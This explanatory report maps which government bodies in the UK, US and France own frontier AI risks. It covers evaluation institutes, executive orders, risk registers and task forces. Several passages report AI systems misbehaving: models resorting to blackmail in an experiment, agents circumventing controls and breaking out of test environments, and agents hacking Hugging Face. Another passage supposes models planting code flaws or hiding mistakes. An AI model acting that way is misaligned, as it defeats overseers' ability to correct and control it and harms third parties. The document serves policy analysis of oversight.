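# Which Government Agencies Own Which AI Risks, and Why It Matters

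## What does it mean for an agency to own an AI risk?

Governments mostly handle AI risks through agencies that predate the technology, such as defence ministries, intelligence services, commerce and innovation departments, labour ministries and consumer-protection agencies. Each covers its own subject, but one general-purpose model can answer questions about viruses, draft contracts that junior lawyers used to write, and produce thousands of fake product reviews. Defence and health officials ordinarily deal with pathogens, labour ministries with lost work, and consumer-protection agencies with fake reviews, yet all of them are dealing with the same product from the same company.

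A risk owner is the public body that answers for a risk, formally or in practice. Owners differ between countries and can change quickly. Britain, for example, broke up the department at the centre of its AI policy in July 2026. A statement about who owns an AI risk therefore needs a date. It also needs to specify what "own" means, because several bodies usually share the work.

### The models and the four risks

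Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing such a model before its public release. Testers might ask it for help with a pathogen, have it attack a practice computer network, or give it a long task and check whether it keeps to its instructions.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate cites an experiment set in a fictional company, where models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. In what the Library calls passive loss of control, people stop supervising the system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque, because they trust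 it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In active loss of control, the system itself undermines supervision, for instance by deceiving its overseers.

In January the Library reported that experts agreed existing systems were not capable of undermining human control. But on 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a ministerial statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), about several incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using digital tools. Agents had circumvented technical controls, and in one case had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. All the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan thought existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented them.

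Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make or spread a harmful pathogen or toxin. It can happen without misalignment, since the model may do exactly what a malicious user asks. Labour disruption covers job losses, falling wages and blocked entry to occupations. It can happen even when no user is malicious, the model works as advertised and the employer breaks no law. Disinformation is deliberately false or deceptive content that people make or spread with AI, including content from foreign influence operations. Because these risks differ in who is at fault, if anyone is, they tend to fall to different parts of government.

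### Four functions of ownership

The first function is setting policy, which includes defining danger thresholds. A government might decide, for example, how much help with a pathogen a model may give before its developer has to add safeguards. The second is evaluation, which means measuring what models can do and what they tend to do. The third is making and enforcing rules, which requires legal authority over companies. The fourth is incident response, which requires people on call, a chain of command and a way to reach the affected systems.

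A single body could in principle do all of this. In practice the work is often spread out, as it was for loss of control in the UK in October 2026:

- **Policy** sat with the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government, alongside a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce.
- **Evaluation** belonged to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body that dates from 2023.
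- **Rules** were thin. The House of Lords Library had found no AI-specific legislation in January. In October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers were exploring whether to address the risk through a bill on cyber security.
- **Response** was still in preparation. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, were studying how to handle an incident involving AI agents.

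The split matters because the functions depend on one another. An evaluator that finds a dangerous model cannot stop its release unless it has power over the developer or can persuade somebody who does. An evaluator also may not cover every risk. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 5 March (Narayan, 2026), describes AISI's focus as cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. The list does not include jobs, which is understandable because a laboratory test can show that a model can do an accountant's work, but not how many firms will dismiss their accountants.

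A function can also pass from one agency to another during an emergency. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* gives the example of flooding, where the environment department leads the response to a significant flood and the department for housing and communities leads the recovery. Under the same guidance, a lead department finds the other departments concerned, settles who does what, and coordinates them, but it does not take sole responsibility for the risk.

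An agency can take an interest in a risk without owning it. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, spoke publicly of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" and said that his service was looking into them. His remarks showed that MI5 was thinking about loss of control, but they did not make it the body that sets the policy, tests the models or writes the rules.

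### The kinds of agency

Assigning a risk to an agency gives it to people with particular training, legal tools and settled habits about what to publish. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual countries depart from it.

| Kind of body | Main legal powers | Typical staff | Usual audience | Habits of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Directs armed forces, buys equipment, classifies information | Officers, engineers, weapons scientists | Ministers, commanders, allies | Publishes strategies and budgets; keeps capabilities and weaknesses secret |
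| Intelligence service | Collects secret information under statute or warrant; seldom regulates companies | Analysts, linguists, mathematicians, cyber specialists | Head of government and a small cleared circle | Secret by default, with occasional public warnings |
| Commerce or innovation department | Sets or supports standards, gives grants, in some countries licenses exports | Economists, engineers, policy officials | Companies, investors, researchers | Consults openly; protects commercial secrets |
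| Labour ministry | Sets and enforces workplace rules, funds training or benefits | Labour economists, statisticians, inspectors | Employers, unions, job-seekers | Publishes statistics and guidance; protects personal records |
| Consumer-protection agency | Demands documents, brings cases or imposes penalties over unfair and deceptive practices | Lawyers, investigators, economists | Consumers, companies, courts | Investigates in confidence; publishes complaints, settlements and rulings |

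Some bodies fit in more than one row. The NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, but much of its work is public advice, and in August 2026 it published guidance for organisations on deploying AI agents securely. AISI is even harder to place. It spent its first years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), an innovation department, while testing for dangers that would also concern a defence ministry. DSIT also commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to get more economic benefit from AI. DSIT was therefore a dual-mandate agency, charged with both promoting an industry and guarding against its harms.

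### The British risk registers

The UK routinely assigns national risks to named departments, which makes it a good example of formal ownership. Under its lead government department model, the department that handles a subject day to day must identify the serious risks in it and ensure that response and recovery plans exist. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) sets out the procedure. A lead department owns each risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It estimates the risk's likelihood over the next two to five years and its impact, using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event. Expert panels with independent chairs then review the assessment.

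The National Risk Register is the public version of that document. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the July 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, and leaves out some highly sensitive matters. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden, time-limited events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, one that weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years.

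The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. One of its 26 risks is "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The AI chapter concentrates on frontier models and covers job displacement, convincing disinformation and the possible design of bioweapons, but it does not discuss loss of control. Disinformation, engineering biology and skills shortages also have separate chapters under other themes, so an official looking for the government's view of AI-made disinformation has at least two chapters to consult. The analysis carries less weight as a plan than the acute assessment does, because its mitigations are examples that "may not represent current government policy".

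The third document is the AI Risk Register. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, DSIT minister Feryal Clark (2024) explained that the department had set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to maintain a register of AI risks to national security, the economy and society. According to an earlier DSIT answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the central team owned the register and the process for assessing risks, but worked with "relevant risk owning departments, agencies and regulators" on mitigation. Other bodies therefore owned most of the risks on the register. A member of Parliament had asked how many risks it held; DSIT gave no figure and said that publication would begin in spring 2024.

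### Where loss of control is recorded

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office's written answer of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), made no commitment. Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it, and that DSIT's AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios. Only the last point addressed the question, because the AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis does not mention loss of control.

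DSIT was also asked how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026) replied on 5 March that models might behave "in unintended or unforeseen ways", that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and that AISI was researching it. He gave no definition and did not say whether departments had a common one. DSIT may well have had a working definition, since it is hard to write scenarios without one. But in July 2025 the research organisation RAND, in work commissioned by the government, had recommended that governments adopt a clear, shared definition and criteria for detecting a case. Without those, officials in different departments can disagree about whether the plan for loss of control applies to the same incident.

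The problem extends beyond the UK government. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that the term "loss of control" appears in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means.

By October 2026 the Cabinet Office was describing loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This definition is a start, but it fits the active route much better than the passive one, in which people stop checking the systems.

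AI was still classed as a chronic risk when the new National Risk Register came out in July, but the UK Government guide requires the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, make their events worse. This seems sensible for misuse, because whoever owns the risk of a biological attack has to think about what AI adds to it. It fits loss of control less well, because that is not obviously a worse version of a disaster that some department already plans for.

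### Named owners and resourced owners

A department can be assigned a risk and still be unable to do much about it. How much it can do depends on money, staff who understand the subject, and authority over companies and other departments. The British reorganisation of 2026 made all three uncertain.

On 21 July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). Two weeks later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's responsibilities might "lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). By September the minister for AI held posts in both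 the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department.

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for officials who build or buy AI systems, came out on 8 September, seven weeks after the break-up, but still placed the central AI risk team in DSIT, perhaps because the text was an old draft. More importantly, the guidance only "encourages" departments to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with the central team, so the team depends on what other departments choose to report.

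Funding to address an AI risk can come from outside the agency named as its owner. In his September statement, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The announcement came through the Cabinet Office, but the commitment was part of the Defence Investment Plan. Whoever controls the defence budget therefore has some influence over both risks, regardless of which owners the registers list.

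Authority over companies was the least settled of the three. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Five weeks later, the government was still examining how it might identify serious incidents and near misses and have them reported.

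Under the crisis handbook, when an emergency has no obvious lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office on which department should take charge and coordinates the response until one does, Tevye Markson reports in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. This rule ensures that someone convenes a meeting, but it cannot supply the specialists or oblige a company to disclose what its model did.

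## Which US agencies are responsible for misaligned or dangerous frontier models?

In the United States, responsibility for dangerous frontier models rests mostly on presidential directives and voluntary agreements with developers, because Congress has passed no general AI law. In November 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was responsible for deciding which models counted as especially capable at hacking. A small centre in the Commerce Department tested models with their developers' consent, and a new task force under the Director of National Intelligence coordinated the federal effort. No agency was clearly assigned to deal with misalignment.

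### The testing centre at Commerce

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST is a sensible place to develop ways to measure a model's abilities, but it does not regulate companies, so the institute depended on their cooperation. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November.

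In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "Safety" from the name, but the institute kept testing models. A year later, according to Horizon's guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, CAISI had a mandate to lead evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security, including cyber and biological ones, and had also examined foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. Horizon places technical specialists in federal offices.

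CAISI got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. A few days later the notice disappeared from its website. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Gold, cites people familiar with the matter who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order that President Trump was planning to sign. CAISI was also told to step back and to stop communicating with the public or meeting with other agencies.

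So CAISI, the one civilian body with testing agreements and a technical staff, was absent while other agencies were dividing up the work. Officials disagreed about whether it should return. Gold reports that some in the administration wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others thought that only CAISI had the right people and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate matters. There were also suggestions of moving CAISI to a different department or into the White House. OpenAI argued publicly that evaluation belonged in a civilian agency. CAISI remained partly involved through its work on evaluations with the NSA's AI Security Center, and by late June Horizon judged that Commerce had become more central again.

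In autumn 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the evidence is thin. If they are right, CAISSI is still formally part of the Commerce Department but in practice answers partly to the White House.

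Critics of the change quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money, and both could happen. The critics' worry is harder to check than it would have been a year earlier, because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

### The order of 2 June

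CAISI had lost its press notice because of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The order was a response to that kind of model, and most of it is about defending computers.

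Section 1 sets a policy of promoting innovation, avoiding "overly burdensome regulation", and working with companies to harden government and private systems. Section 2 assigns defensive tasks, most due within 30 days, by 2 July. The Committee on National Security Systems, which makes the rules for classified networks, had to prioritise defending them. The Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, had to do the same for the department's own systems.

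The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was given responsibility for civilian networks. It had to issue binding directives to other federal agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Treasury, a newcomer to AI policy, had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate how they found software flaws and distributed patches. Treasury would consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. Two other offices had smaller jobs: the White House budget office had to look for grant money, and the federal personnel office had 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

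Section 3 deals with the models themselves. Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) share the lead. They have to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (through the head of NIST). By 1 August they were to have a system that would work roughly like this:

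1. The lead agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and the government sets a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
3. If the model passes, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
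4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The director of the NSA makes the decisive judgement. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model; Horizon reads it as including rulings on individual models. In either case, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. Commerce is not on that list. Its experts can comment on the design of the tests and the framework, but the NSA does not have to consult them when it makes the determination.

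Every step is voluntary for developers. Trump also specified that Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a company that never contacts the NSA does not violate the order. However, Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which can be strong. In 2026, Commerce used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models.

Section 4 requires the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The order mentions AI agents only in this section, as tools that criminals might use.

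Implementing the framework took longer than the timetable implied. After a run of incidents with AI agents that began in July, Gold still found companies confused about which types of models the government would review. A White House official said work with industry on implementation was continuing. Some of the responsible offices were also short-staffed. In June CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year. The National Cyber Director's office, which reportedly led much of the drafting and has a consulting role at nearly every step, had only a few dozen employees.

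### The national security memorandum

Trump issued a companion directive the same month, national security presidential memorandum NSPM-11, which covers how defence, intelligence and related agencies use and protect AI. According to Horizon, the memorandum further expands the NSA's role. The agency's AI Security Center is to partner with willing companies to protect frontier technology from threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The work could include mock attacks on models, help with vetting staff and advice on securing data centres. The NSA also co-leads a joint strategy for managing AI risks across the national security agencies, including baseline security practices.

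The Department of Energy is absent from the June order, but the memorandum directs it to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, and to support planning for the computing power that security agencies will need. This includes commissioning high-security computing facilities and a "test range" for national security uses of AI. The department is well suited to this work because its national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Horizon considers the laboratories a plausible place for some model evaluations if the Commerce centre shrinks.

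The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, is mainly tasked with intelligence on foreign AI. The DNI leads in setting priorities for collecting and analysing information about adversaries' models, how adversaries use them, and foreign policies that could threaten US security. The DNI also co-leads a training curriculum for security agencies' staff and exchanges through which the agencies are to share data and models.

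The memorandum does not mention Commerce. Together, the two directives shifted primary responsibility from a civilian measurement agency towards defence and intelligence agencies, at least on paper. Much of this shift makes sense for the tasks involved. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network may reveal weaknesses that an adversary could use, and the NSA is used to handling such information. It also employs some of the government's best cyber specialists. But these advantages are specific to cyber work and apply only partly to testing whether a model will follow its instructions.

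### The September accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar events. The president responded on 29 September, when he hosted technology executives at the White House, with an executive order about terminology and a separate accord with the industry (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

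The White House's order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term has the same meaning that US law already gives to AI. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the existing one. The definition could matter more than the name, because the reach of any future law would depend on which systems it defines as SI.

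The accord is the document that deals with safety. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It is voluntary, and Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies. When a reporter asked whether the participants thought regulation unnecessary, he again spoke of self-regulation and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told the same gathering that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

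This arrangement gives developers the first responsibility for the risk. They run the tests, decide what counts as a failure and fix it, and the government steps in if somebody commits a crime. One argument for this is that the companies know their models best and can act within hours, but nobody outside has to confirm that they acted. ABC News reports that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

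### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the DNI, in charge. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), another Associated Press story, lists among its members Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, instead reports that Clayton and Ferguson lead the group together. It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

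The Force's mandate is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. The British innovation department had a similar dual mandate, but the Force is closer to the head of government. It is also supposed to consult widely, including with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure.

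A more specific job is to implement the September accord. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, adds that Clayton may permit industry leaders to form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American finance has used this model for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020. But federal law requires most brokers to join and gives the commission power over the body's rules. Without a similar law, an AI self-regulatory body could discipline only companies that chose to join, and those companies would be free to leave.

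The Force had begun work by 16 October. It started a 120-day clock, which would run out in mid-February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its tone was firmer than in September.

It is uncertain how far the Force can back up the warning. A president cannot give a task force legal power over private companies without a statute, so the Force's leverage probably lies in its members' own agencies. The FTC, for example, might bring a deception case against a company that did not take safety measures it had publicly promised, and the Pentagon can decide whose models to buy. Clayton's own office has much less leverage because it oversees intelligence agencies and does not regulate American companies. Its main AI assignment in June concerned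 foreign models, but four months later Clayton was asking American laboratories to admit their failures.

The White House pointed to the Force again in November, when the Associated Press asked about CAISSI. It also said Trump had commissioned his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on risks. David Sacks, who co-chaired the council in June, had reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the June order. Huang, who later signed the accord, was also a member in June. The council is well placed to find out what the industry thinks, but it is an awkward choice to judge the industry's products independently.

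### Who answers for misalignment?

The NSA's threshold is the closest thing to a formal danger test in the US system, but it measures how well a model can hack, not whether it is misaligned. A model's hacking skill doesn't show whether it will follow instructions faithfully or lie to its developers about having finished a task. The June order never mentions misalignment or loss of control.

The test is still defensible, because a model has to be good at hacking to break out of a well-guarded test environment, so a cyber threshold should identify most of the models that could do it. The July incident fits this argument, since it involved a break-in at another organisation. But the threshold would only show that a model could escape, not how likely it was to try. Some dangerous behaviour also needs little hacking. A model that writes code for its own developer could plant a flaw using access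 it already has, and an agent managing a company's accounts could hide a mistake without breaking into anything.

The voluntary framework may also give the government access too late. It provides access for up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, but the July incidents happened earlier, while companies were still testing their systems. A developer may ask about a model under development at any time. If it doesn't, the government could first learn that the model is dangerous from someone the model has attacked.

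Other parts of the system address related problems without taking full responsibility for misalignment. NSPM-11 provides for research into better ways of testing AI systems and into what makes them secure, including robustness and control. "Control" here is close to alignment researchers' use of the term, which means keeping a model within limits even if it works against them. Horizon suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, may play a part. That would make this a research programme and leave open who acts on the results. CAISI also has relevant experience. Its former senior technical adviser, Paul Christiano, previously worked as a researcher at OpenAI and has estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. But Horizon describes the centre's mandate as focused on capabilities that matter for national security. The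 centre could probably test for misalignment under that mandate if developers agreed, but nothing obliges it to.

If the July incident happened again, the FBI, which leads on cyber intrusions, could investigate the break-in. Prosecutors would have trouble finding a defendant, because the main computer-crime law generally requires a person who acted knowingly or intentionally, and the engineers may not have intended a break-in. CISA could help protect federal networks and warn infrastructure operators. CAISI could examine the model if the developer let it. The Force would expect a report. None of them has a clear duty to decide whether the developer may continue. In the summer, OpenAI made that decision itself, halting training for several weeks while it made internal changes.

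Administration officials defend the spread of responsibilities by pointing out that AI touches many industries, and their supporters add that a fixed regime could soon be out of date. These are fair reasons to involve several agencies, but they don't explain why none of those agencies should be answerable for a model that escapes its developer's control. Gold found little consensus at the White House about who was ultimately responsible for overseeing AI. The Force has since become the obvious candidate because it asks for incident reports and answers directly to the president, but its published task is to coordinate, and its incident reporting may still depend on whether companies choose to take part.

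The table lists the main bodies by function. The dates show when each set of responsibilities was last known to apply. "Rules" includes enforcement.

| Body | Policy | Evaluation | Rules | Response | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates the federal effort and carries out the accord | None known | Its leader may permit an industry self-regulatory body | Has told developers to report incidents | October 2026 |
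| White House offices | National Cyber Director and science adviser help shape the voluntary framework | Consulted on the cyber threshold; one office reportedly receives informal reports from CAISSI | No direct power over developers under the June order | National Cyber Director advises on the clearinghouse | November 2026 |
| NSA | Co-leads a risk strategy for national security agencies | Helps develop the classified cyber tests; its director designates covered frontier models | None over developers under the June order | Advises on the clearinghouse | June 2026 |
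| Treasury | Co-designs the voluntary framework | Helps develop the cyber tests | None over developers under the June order | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | June 2026 |
| CISA | Co-designs the voluntary framework | Helps develop the cyber tests | Binds civilian federal agencies, but not developers | Defends civilian federal networks | June 2026 |
| CAISSI (Commerce) | Its parent, NIST, advises on the framework | Tests models under voluntary agreements | None | No formal role in the June order | November 2026 |
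| Export-control bureau (Commerce) | No role in the June directives | None in the June directives | Can restrict exports of models | None in the June directives | June 2026 |
| Department of Energy | Supports planning for secure computing | Supports a test range for national security uses | None over developers in the June directives | None in the June directives | June 2026 |
| Director of National Intelligence, apart from the Force | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI | Oversees analysis of adversaries' models | None over developers | None in the June directives | June 2026 |
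| Justice Department and FBI | Prioritise crimes committed with AI | None in the June directives | Prosecute under existing criminal law | FBI investigates intrusions | June 2026 |

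## Which bodies are responsible for misaligned models in other countries?

In other countries, as in the United States, the body that tests frontier models usually belongs to a ministry for industry, science or digital affairs. This is the case in the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia. In the UK and France, the testing body answers at least partly to offices around the prime minister. China divides the work among several ministries and has no single official testing institute. The written mandates of testing bodies often leave out misalignment.

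### The United Kingdom

The new government broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the public sector's own use of AI (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The same reorganisation created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce, which reports directly to the prime minister (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, statement to Parliament, 12 October 2026).

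In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop, writing for the think tank Institute for Government, calls the break-up a mistake because DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital services. Neither of the AI minister's two departments now runs those services. This argument mainly concerns how well the public sector adopts AI. For misalignment, the move has a clear advantage because AISI's findings can more directly reach the one person who can overrule every department.

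AISI used that route on 29 November, when it wrote to Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read passages to a committee of MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. AISI stressed its uncertainty but believed that, unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. It also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

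Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). So by the end of November, the prime minister had taken personal charge of policy on loss of control, with AISI as evaluator and adviser.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a statement that the government repeated in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said the institute focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It did not work on freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to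 study criminal misuse.

Kyle's list covers only things that people do with AI, but further down he warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves", citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He called the institute critical to dealing with those risks. The AI Security Institute's undated job advert for an *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, from its years in DSIT, includes "the possibility of loss of control" in its main list, next to weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In July 2025, AISI also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making advanced systems act as people intend.

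Misalignment is therefore part of AISI's job in practice. But its remit is set out in ministers' statements and its own descriptions of its work, not in law, so a future minister could narrow it as easily as Kyle changed the institute's name.

Some of AISI's ties to the intelligence world come through its staff. Adam Beaumont, its interim director from autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to the UK government's biography of him, *Interim Director*. Transformer interpreted his appointment as cementing the institute's focus on national security in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology adviser who had helped set up AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The job advert for someone to lead up to three risk analysts also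 required developed vetting, one of the highest levels of British security clearance.

Kyle named the NCSC, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners. In October 2026 Narayan said that the culture department, which now runs the government's digital services, was also involved in their joint planning for incidents with AI agents.

These connections seem to help AISI influence the rest of government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, judged it more influential across its own government than its American counterpart, although neither could regulate developers. Jade Leung, for example, was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the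 AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This influence depends on who holds the posts, so it could fade when they leave.

### France

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. It is a partnership of four existing bodies, with no separate legal identity:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, helps to protect government and critical networks. It includes CERT-FR, the incident-response team that appears in ANSSI's *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026).
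- Inria is the national research institute for computer science. In autumn 2026 it launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating how safe and reliable AI systems are, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image-processing and robotic ones, when LNE (2025) described its part in the institute.
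- PEReN is a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms and their algorithms.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer the partnership. The SGDSN coordinates security policy across ministries and sits under the prime minister's office, as InDiplomacy notes, while the directorate supports French business. ANSSI and VIGINUM, which detects foreign disinformation, both belong to the SGDSN, and PEReN has administrative ties to the directorate. France has therefore given each half of the institute's dual mandate its own sponsor. This may protect security work from commercial pressure better than a single innovation ministry would, but the two sponsors can also disagree.

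INESIA started with three missions: to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation. It has since adopted its first work plan. Nicolas Roche, head of the SGDSN, listed the plan among the state's recent strategic documents at a parliamentary hearing in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026).

INESIA presented work in four areas on 7 December 2026, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. Researchers measure how far models can contribute to a cyberattack and how much sensitive biology and chemistry knowledge models share. They also study AI agents and examine the positions models take on narratives in public debate.

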